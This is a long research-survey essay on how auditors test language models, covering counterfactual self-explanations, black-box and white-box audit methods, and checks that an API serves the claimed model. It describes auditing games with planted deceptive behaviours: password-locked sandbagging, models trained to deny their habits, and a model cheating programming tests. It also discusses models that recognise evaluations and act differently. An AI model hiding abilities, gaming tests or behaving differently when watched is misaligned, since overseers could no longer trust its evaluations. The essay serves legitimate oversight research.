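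When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. Validity on the income dataset fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that did work were very close to minimal, with an average excess distance of 0.01–0.02 for o3. Across all models and datasets, the share of edits that were exactly minimal rose from 2.9% to 14.9%. Failed small edits may be worse for a user than successful large ones, because they give the user a false belief about the model. For example, a doctor might be told that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed a model's prediction when it would not have.

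The researchers checked several possible causes. Inconsistent answers did not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B. They reworded the income question 50 times, and 91% of the model's failed edits failed with every wording. Some models were poor at comparing distances, but o3 picked the closest of four houses every time in a separate test. The researchers then read 30 samples of reasoning from a DeepSeek model. It compared the sizes of possible edits correctly but did not predict how it would answer after each edit, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%, and the predictions were often wrong.

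Mayne and colleagues suggest that standard training does not reward models for learning to predict how they would behave in another conversation. The models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### What improves with size

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models were much better at editing a text so that their own answer changed. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The share of valid edits, meaning those that changed the model's answer, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, that share was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest.

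By contrast, Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks may explain the difference. Anyone who understands a film review can see which words make it negative, so a better reader will write better edits. But the price at which a model changes its answer about a house is specific to that model, and a model cannot find it just by reading well. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original, but could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked.

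They also varied how they asked for the edit. Leaving the first answer in the conversation while the model wrote the edit gave the highest validity in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The test is still sound as long as the model answers the edited text in a new conversation.

Asking the model to name the important words first, as in FIZLE's guided version, reduced the average edit from 25% to 20% of the text. The edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence. But average validity was 63%, compared with 62% for the plain prompt, and validity fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. The greater overlap with human evidence therefore did not make the edits a better guide to the model's behaviour.

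### Why a valid edit is weak evidence of self-knowledge

In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a model classifies "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative, rewrites it as "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and classifies the new version as positive. The edit is valid but not sparse, and almost any competent classifier would have given the two sentences the same labels.

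A large enough rewrite changes almost any answer, just as almost any model will classify the largest house in the dataset as expensive. A model can write such an edit from general knowledge of films or houses, without any knowledge of itself, and the same might be true of a small edit. To show self-knowledge, the model would have to predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence.

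### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Special training might teach models to predict how they would respond to an edit, even if ordinary training does not. Karvonen and colleagues tried this using the results of their automated CHIVE experiments. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit to the prompt and asked whether the edit would substantially change how often a particular behaviour occurred. The model had to answer yes or no, and the correct answer was determined by the measured result. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

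Earlier work had mostly trained and tested models on planted hints, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. Karvonen and colleagues left hints out of the training and used them only for testing. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of cases where it had not. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so false positives were still common.

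The larger model had the opposite problem and missed most of the influential hints. Even after training, it recognised only 11% of them in moral disputes and 45% in multiple-choice questions, though it almost never called a hint influential when it wasn't. Its underlying probabilities separated influential hints from the rest better than its yes-or-no answers did.

The training also carried over to new CHIVE investigations, including simulated conversations from an automated auditing tool that had supplied none of the training data. This is broader generalisation than earlier studies had reported. Karvonen and colleagues scored the models by how often they gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Both models improved substantially, but only to within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, a separate capable model that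 had read the same conversations without special training.

A further experiment tested whether the models had useful access to their own internal states. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict Qwen's behaviour, using the same 23,944 examples, and then did the same for Llama's behaviour. A model with such access should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither did. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues had found this advantage for the same two models in a narrower test with planted hints, so the question isn't settled.

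Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The researchers had other models use these explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently cited specific counterfactuals and were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can send prompts to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its result. They defend the prediction task as practice for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a reply. Success on edits that can be checked might justify more trust in answers to those questions, but only if the two kinds of question are similar enough.

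An auditor could also save money by using predictions to discard unpromising edits before testing them. At the earlier estimate of 1.7 cents per call to GPT-6 Astra, testing an edit with 30 replies costs about 50 cents. A model other than the target can make the predictions. Claude predicted the effects about as well as the trained models did, and a model trained on another's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own. An auditor could therefore train an open model on the results of experiments with a closed one. The Qwen3-8B training data cost about $26,000 in calls to Claude, and an auditor would also have to pay for the closed model's replies.

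### Testing what the model proposes

When a language model writes a counterfactual, an auditor should treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the target model. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 replies. An auditor who accepted the stated reason would have missed the effect of the list's order.

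Suppose a health chatbot shows no crisis banner to a suicidal patient and, when asked why, replies that the patient's normal blood results made the case seem less urgent. The auditor can check this by sampling new conversations with and without the results. But if a separate filter controls the banner, the chatbot may have no information about what triggers it, so even a correct reply could be a guess.

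## Does inside access find more? The comparative evidence

An auditor who can only send prompts can find counterfactuals and check them. Whether access to the model's internals would help the auditor find more is partly an empirical question, and several groups have tested it. Inside access helped with some tasks, but with others it made no difference or even made the auditor worse.

### The argument for white-box audits

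Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for inside access in 2024. As far as the public knew, all outside audits of leading closed models had by then been black-box.

Casper and colleagues argue, in part, that gradients make it easier to find inputs on which a model fails. Many black-box attacks do the same search indirectly. Some estimate the gradient from many queries, and several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a gradient search on an open model. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, but point out that the two approaches find different failures. Many black-box searches produce ordinary language, while gradient searches can produce gibberish that no person would think of trying. Finding such inputs matters more for security than for explanation, because people can't learn much from a counterfactual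 they can't read.

An auditor with inside access can also attack a model by altering its activations instead of its input text. Activations are continuous, so gradient descent works on them without the workarounds that text needs. A model that withstands these attacks should also withstand prompts that have similar effects on its activations. But some alterations don't correspond to any possible prompt, so a model that fails may still be safe in practice.

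Inside access should also help auditors diagnose failures. If an auditor can trace a failure to particular components, the developer can repair them. After a black-box audit, the developer's main remedy is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may not fix the underlying problem.

Casper and colleagues also argue that inside access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. A chatbot might, for instance, answer differently once a user has said they are conservative or liberal. An auditor with black-box access can only collect examples and look for pandering, while one with white-box access could train a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of user. If that proved impossible,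 it would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

The logic is sound, but the test will rarely give the reassuring result. A competent model will almost always encode that a user has called themselves conservative, because the fact may be useful later in the conversation. The classifier will then find this information, but that doesn't show that the model panders. If the classifier fails, a more powerful one might still succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

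### O'Neil's reply

Casper and colleagues listed five limits of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out such audits, replied within weeks on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She agrees that three of these limits exist but denies that they are flaws.

O'Neil thinks an audit should establish whether a system is treating people badly, as in the case of Black patients and the health company Optum. Finding the faulty component is a job for engineers. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. O'Neil also dismisses explanations of algorithms as "almost always nonsense".

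O'Neil rejects the other two criticisms outright. Casper and colleagues say that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs are worth trying. O'Neil replies that her audits use all the historical data she can get, so they measure how a system treated real people. Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased. O'Neil says that an auditor does not need to care about the reasoning if the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

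This is a strong answer for a system that has already made thousands of decisions about people. Records of those decisions are better evidence of unequal treatment than anything an auditor is likely to read from activations. But black-box access doesn't include those records, so the company has to hand them over or a regulator has to demand them. Ramaswamy and colleagues had to invent patients when they tested ChatGPT Health. Records also can't cover a model the company hasn't released, or a failure no user has triggered. And it is hard to establish that a model "consistently" passes if it can recognise a test and behave differently.

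O'Neil's dismissal of explanations does not apply to a counterfactual that an auditor has tested. "Deleting the blood results brings back the crisis banner" is a claim about what the system does to its users, which is what O'Neil wants auditors to check. By testing the edit, the auditor also addresses Casper and colleagues' complaint that black-box counterfactual methods often fail to identify causes, at least for that edit. The remaining dispute is whether inside access would lead the auditor to better edits, or to failures that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

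### Gradient search against a prompted model

McAleese and Keane compared methods with and without gradients on the same classifiers, two versions of a small language model called BERT. They used 1,000 items from each of two datasets. The classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative in one dataset, and decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question in the other.

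They measured plausibility by GPT-2's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means more natural text. CLOSS and HotFlip use the classifier's gradients, while Polyjuice and FIZLE do not. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the edits for FIZLE in this comparison.

| Method | Gradients | Film reviews: labels changed | Film reviews: perplexity | Questions: labels changed | Questions: perplexity |
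|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | Yes | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| HotFlip | Yes | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| FIZLE, naive prompt | No | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided prompt | No | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |
| Polyjuice | No | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |

CLOSS was the most reliable method on both datasets, but all three methods without gradients produced more natural text. Polyjuice achieved its low perplexity on film reviews partly by rewriting much of the sentence, which makes the result less impressive.

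HotFlip uses gradients, but on film reviews it changed fewer labels than GPT-4 Turbo did with either prompt. This may be partly because McAleese and Keane let HotFlip and CLOSS change no more than 30% of the tokens, a limit they did not apply to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo did much worse on the questions, where the words that matter to the classifier are harder to guess. McAleese and Keane suggest that, for some datasets, nobody can reliably identify those words without the gradients.

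Their experiment can't establish that, because the gradient methods had another advantage. CLOSS could test many edits on the classifier and keep the most promising, while GPT-4 Turbo wrote one edit without feedback from the classifier. The gap between 99% and 42% therefore reflects both gradients and repeated attempts, which any auditor with black-box access can make. The gap was much smaller in Pope and Fern's earlier comparison, where a method without gradients could test its edits on the classifier.

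### Letting the prompted model try again

In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) measured how much a prompted model gains from repeated attempts. A language model edits a text, and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the label has not changed, the language model tries again, usually with some information about the failed attempt. The process stops when the label changes or after a fixed number of rounds.

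The table shows results for OLMo 2 7B, the smallest of the three editing models. The figures are averages over film reviews, news topics and two versions of the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| What the editing model received | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, with FIZLE's naive prompt | 40% |
| Further attempts, with no other information | 75% |
| Further attempts and the classifier's confidence | 81% |
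| Further attempts and the words that a gradient method ranked as most important | 79% |
| Further attempts and a random list of "important" words | 80% |

Most of the improvement came with the extra attempts, but the prompts also differed, so the comparison with FIZLE is not exact. Once the model could try again, a list of words based on gradients helped no more than a random list. Wang and colleagues found that the editing models often ignored the list and rephrased whole sentences.

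The larger models also benefited in most cases. With the classifier's confidence as feedback, Llama 3.3 70B changed 89% of news labels, compared with 42% in a single attempt. But the edited articles were much less similar to the originals, so some of the gain in validity came with a loss of sparsity. Qwen3 32B improved only from 45% to 47% on one version of the sentence task.

These results weaken the case for gradients that rests on McAleese and Keane's figures, but they do not show that gradients are useless. Wang and colleagues used gradients only to find which words mattered, and then gave those words to a language model. They did not test HotFlip or CLOSS, which also use gradients to choose replacements. A fair comparison would give a gradient search and a prompted model the same number of calls to the classifier, and neither study did this.

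The number of calls matters more in a chatbot audit, because each attempt may take 30 paid replies. The share of labels changed could therefore understate how much a gradient would help an auditor of a closed model.

### Reading activations to predict what an edit will do

Inside access gives an auditor more than gradients. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their CHIVE experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with the target model and a description of an edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change a particular behaviour. In some runs, it could also call one of the tools up to five times.

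An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes in words what the activations at a chosen token represent. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features, each with a short label. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had worked in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours.

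The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B on 1,294 edits. Two other models repeated Claude's task. As before, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

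No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues tried more tool calls, more tokens per call and different instructions, and had another Claude model spend a night optimising the set-up, but none of this improved the results.

The tools did influence Claude's predictions. In one conversation, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's output showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot, so Claude correctly lowered its estimate that the reminder would help from 50% to 25%.

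In another case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Claude had leaned towards the right answer.

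Karvonen and colleagues looked for a reason in the autoencoder's output. It usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but for the 479 edits they examined that did change the behaviour, only three sets of descriptions stated that one caused the other. Weaker hints were common but gave Claude little information that it couldn't get from reading the conversation.

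The experiment provides little evidence about gradients because none of the tools used them. An activation shows what the model has represented, while a gradient estimates how the output would respond to a change, which is closer to what Claude had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that alter activations, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. Im and colleagues did alter activations, and traced part of a remark's influence through a model.

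CHIVE's test set may also have put the tools at a disadvantage, because it favours behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, which Claude could read without them. Inside access might be more useful when the cause is not in the text. Both models in the main experiment were also open and far smaller than the leading closed models.

### Games with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it. The organisers know the right answer, which auditors of real models seldom do. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it.

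*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it could start afresh each time, whereas people can't replay a game once they know the answer. The investigator was tested on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All had further training not to admit to it. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

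With ordinary chat and the ability to write system prompts, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools were black-box ones in which another language model generated a varied set of inputs:

- **Text completion** gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- **User sampling** has the model write the user's next message, and raised it to 53.2%.
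- **Prefilling** makes the model start its reply with chosen words, and raised it to 51.6%.

The same three techniques gave no improvement when the investigator had to come up with the inputs itself. In two-thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the investigator never used it.

Tools that read or altered activations helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they reduced success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, was harmful overall because it led models to confess to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time.

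The investigator, Haiku, could miss the significance of a good clue. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the clue, so part of the shortfall may be due to Haiku rather than the tools.

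For an auditor of a closed model, 58% is too optimistic, because text completion and user sampling require control over the raw text that the model receives, which a chat product does not give. Such an auditor could expect something closer to the 35.5% for ordinary chat, and even that relied on being able to write system prompts. The difference of more than 20 points suggests that a company could make audits much more effective without revealing any activations or gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a gradient search for revealing prompts.

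Inside access was more useful in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. A red team prepared five models. Two had learned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team had to work out which were which.

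In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations, but it could not compute gradients or train the models. After 160 hours, it had classified only one model correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbagging models. Black-box methods failed largely because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to copy a weaker model's answers. The probes correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagging model, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them.

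In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. A single example restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, which exposed the one the team had missed. But training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The game had only one blue team and five models, so it can't give reliable success rates, and the team also had more time and experience by the second phase.

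Adding the password to the prompt is an extreme example of a counterfactual that is hard to find from outside. It is a small edit that changes the model's answers, but no one would think to try it. A gradient search might find such an edit, but Taylor and colleagues do not list gradient search among the methods for either phase.

### Why planted behaviours may flatter inside tools

Karvonen and colleagues think their results differ from those of earlier auditing games because of how researchers plant behaviours. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a secret word, an auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. This strategy has worked on such models.

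It would not have helped with the randomNum error, where the names "max" and "min" misled Gemma. Those names were in the prompt, so nothing in the activations would have looked unusual. The auditor needed to know that the names caused the error, and the tools rarely reported causes.

Planted behaviours can also make black-box tools look more effective than they are. Text completion worked best on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents, finding it in more than 80% of attempts. Those models had learned to continue documents about their own behaviour, which gave text completion an advantage. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

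In other respects, the games may be harder than a real audit, because the red team trained models to hide faults from auditors, which developers do not normally do. A sandbagging model that reasoned about its strategy in writing might be easier to catch, though Taylor and colleagues note that it could also adapt to avoid detection.

### Which audits need inside access

The value of inside access depends on what the auditor wants to know.

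| Audit question | Access needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular edit change the output? | Black-box | Strong. The auditor can run the edit and count the results. |
| Has a system treated one group worse than another? | Records of its decisions | Strong if the records are complete, but they say nothing about situations that have not yet arisen. |
| Which small edit would change the output? | Black-box, with many attempts. Gradients may reduce the number. | Moderate for small classifiers, but no study described above compares the methods with equal numbers of calls. Weak for chatbots. |
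| Which proposed edits are likely to work? | Black-box. Reading activations did not help. | Moderate. The result held for three predictors, but the tests did not include gradients. |
| Does the model have a habit that it will not admit to? | Black-box, preferably with control over the raw text. Activations sometimes help. | Moderate. The comparison covered 56 models, but researchers had planted every behaviour. |
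| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning | Limited. It restored the hidden abilities in one small game but did not reliably identify the culprits. |
| How does an edit take effect inside the model? | White-box | Strong that the access is necessary, but existing methods recover only part of the answer. |
| Is a type of failure impossible? | White-box, at least in principle | Weak. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has done this for a large language model. |

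## What outside testing can establish about a deployed system

An auditor with all of a model's weights and gradients could still miss faults in the product built on it, because these describe only the model. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company usually adds a hidden system prompt, and separate filters may check both the question and the reply. A router may choose which of several models answers. The company can also change any of these parts without telling anyone. A query to the deployed product tests the model and these other parts together.

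A deployed system can go wrong through its system prompt or infrastructure as well as its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developers blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Gradients computed on the intended weights with the intended system prompt would not have revealed any of these problems.

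### When an edit changes a filter's verdict

Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer "Which cleaning products make poisonous gas when mixed?" in all 30 runs. The auditor changes the question to "Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix?", and the chatbot answers in all 30. The edit is a valid counterfactual for the chatbot, but it does not establish that the language model itself refuses because of the words "poisonous gas".

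But the company may run a filter that gives each question a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. If the original question scores 0.85 and the edited one scores 0.7, the filter blocks the first and passes the second. The language model never receives the original question, which it might have answered. In that case, a gradient search on the model would have no refusal to explain, and retraining the model would not help the user.

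An outside auditor can report with confidence that a product refuses one question and answers another, but may not be able to tell whether the model or a separate filter is responsible. Identical wording in every refusal would suggest a filter, but models also learn stock phrases. To identify the source, the auditor needs to test the model and filter separately or see the company's logs.

Routing causes a similar problem. A company might send technical questions to a model that gives dangerous advice in 1% of replies, and everything else to a cheaper model that does so in 20%. Adding a technical term to a question could then cut the rate from 20% to 1% by sending the question to the other model, even if the term doesn't affect either model's advice.

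### When the system changes during the audit

An auditor can also mistake the effect of an unannounced model update for the effect of editing a prompt. If the auditor runs the original prompt on Monday and the edited one on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could account for the whole difference in the outputs. Alternating the two prompts over the same period guards against this, but a later update can still make the finding out of date by the time anyone reads it.

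In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only differences far larger than usual. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply.

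This monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and it needs log-probabilities, which many leading closed models no longer return.

The 2026 method uses only the text of the replies. It relies on prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. Suppose an update raises one token's logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the two rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other token, which almost never appears. The researchers found such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that gave different replies. This worked for most of the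 endpoints they tried, but it requires control over temperature, which OpenAI's reasoning models do not offer.

### What a clean result means

Suppose an auditor tests n prompts, drawn independently from those that users send, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

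(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean samples, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take three million clean samples. At the earlier estimate of 1.7 cents per call to GPT-6 Astra, they would cost about $51,000, and a person or a program would have to check every reply.

Small samples cannot rule out much higher failure rates. In the ChatGPT Health study, the crisis banner appeared in all 16 responses to the message without blood results. Even if those responses are independent samples, the banner could be missing up to 17% of the time.

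An auditor learns more from trying new prompts than from repeating old ones. Suppose 1% of users' prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do. An auditor who runs 100 random prompts 30 times each gets 3,000 replies, but has a 37% chance of picking no bad prompts and missing the problem. With 3,000 different random prompts, that chance is negligible.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those sampled. An auditor who tests short questions in English learns little about how the system handles long conversations in Hindi, and nothing about how it handles an attacker who picks prompts because they cause failures. The company usually has the only record of what users send, so an outside auditor often has to guess what a representative sample would look like.

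A gradient search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. It also does not provide a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, because that requires a random sample, and the search selects inputs that seem likely to cause failures.

### Testing whether two APIs serve the same model

Even a very low bound is useless to people using a different model from the one the auditor tested. A reseller might substitute a cheaper model, or a developer might update its own after the audit.

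*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares replies from an API with replies from a reference copy of the model. The test counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. Suppose two replies from the reference copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the API match at 14, and one from each match at 9. The test statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the API served the same model as the reference copy, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. Shuffling the replies between the two groups and recomputing the statistic shows how large it could get by chance.

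Tests of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove dishonesty, because a provider may have compressed the weights to save money or implemented a setting incorrectly. But some differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

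A provider that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the claimed model to score how surprising each reply is. Legitimate choices by the provider, such as a different temperature, shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for that shift and counts the replies that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged endpoints serving only the claimed model in at most 7% of audits. However, it never detected 10% substitution, and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings.

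Passing such a test is limited evidence because, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, the test checks only that the replies are statistically consistent with the reference model. The tests are also much less useful for closed models. *API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, and for the test by Gao and colleagues, an outsider's only reference is replies from the company itself. The auditor could save replies from the audit and compare them with what ordinary customers receive later. A difference would show that the two services were not the same, but a match would not show that either used the model the company named.

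### Proving which weights produced a reply

Cryptography offers a stronger check if the provider cooperates. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype released in November 2026. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one set of weights. It can then prove, for each reply, that those weights generated the text. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so in principle a company could use FlashProve for a closed model.

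An auditor could check proofs for the replies collected during the audit and publish the commitment to the model's weights. Users could then check that the replies they later receive came from weights with the same commitment.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one high-end GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

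Proving a reply with FlashProve takes roughly 70–95 times as much GPU time as generating it. The comparison is approximate because the proofs used 4-bit weights and the ordinary runs used 8-bit ones. Few providers would do this for every reply, but FlashProve works on replies that the model has already written, so a provider could prove a sample. Proving 1% of replies would add 70–95% to the GPU time. If the provider had substituted another model for 10% of replies, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one substituted reply. Someone other than the provider would have to choose the sample, and only after the replies had been sent.

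Context length is a tighter constraint. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, which a long system prompt could use up by itself. The system could also contain errors. The team proved the protocol's security properties in the proof-checking language Lean, but Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

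FlashProve proves where a reply came from, but a dangerous reply would have as valid a proof as a safe one. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks some questions before they reach the model.

### When the provider is not honest

A provider that can recognise an auditor's requests could treat them differently from everyone else's. Chauvin and colleagues raise this possibility for their own monitoring, but argue that the provider would risk leaving inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep some questions secret and to collect some replies through ordinary customer accounts. They can then use the identity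 tests described above to check whether those accounts receive the same service as the auditors' own.

Explanations from the provider are even harder to trust. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race but tells them that their shoes are the problem. They prove that a user cannot rule out this kind of lie from a single explanation. Comparing several explanations might expose a contradiction, but they found that this was unlikely in practical settings.

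A counterfactual explanation makes a prediction that can be tested, since the customer can change shoes and come back. But a true counterfactual can still hide discrimination. The bouncer may admit that customer in smarter shoes while letting in white customers in trainers. To detect this, an auditor must compare what different people have to change, and even that comparison can mislead. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built models that seemed to demand similar changes from different groups. But after a slight alteration to their data, members of a favoured group could get a better decision with a change up to 20 times smaller.

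### When the model suspects a test

A model can behave differently in a test, even if its developer is honest, because it may recognise that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

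Test results are weaker evidence about ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it classifies a conversation as a test. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of replies when it classifies a conversation as real, and never when it classifies one as a test. If it correctly identifies 96% of test conversations, its failure rate in testing is only 0.04%, and 3,000 samples have a 30% chance of containing no failures. The auditor would then report an upper bound of 0.1%, calculated correctly but from samples that don't represent ordinary use. If the model never mistook ordinary conversations for tests, its failure rate in ordinary use would be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

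The 96% figure does not show that this is happening. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither the thought nor the belief necessarily changes what the model does. The rate in real conversations matters too, because if a model suspected a test just as often there, the suspicion would not make it behave differently in the two settings.

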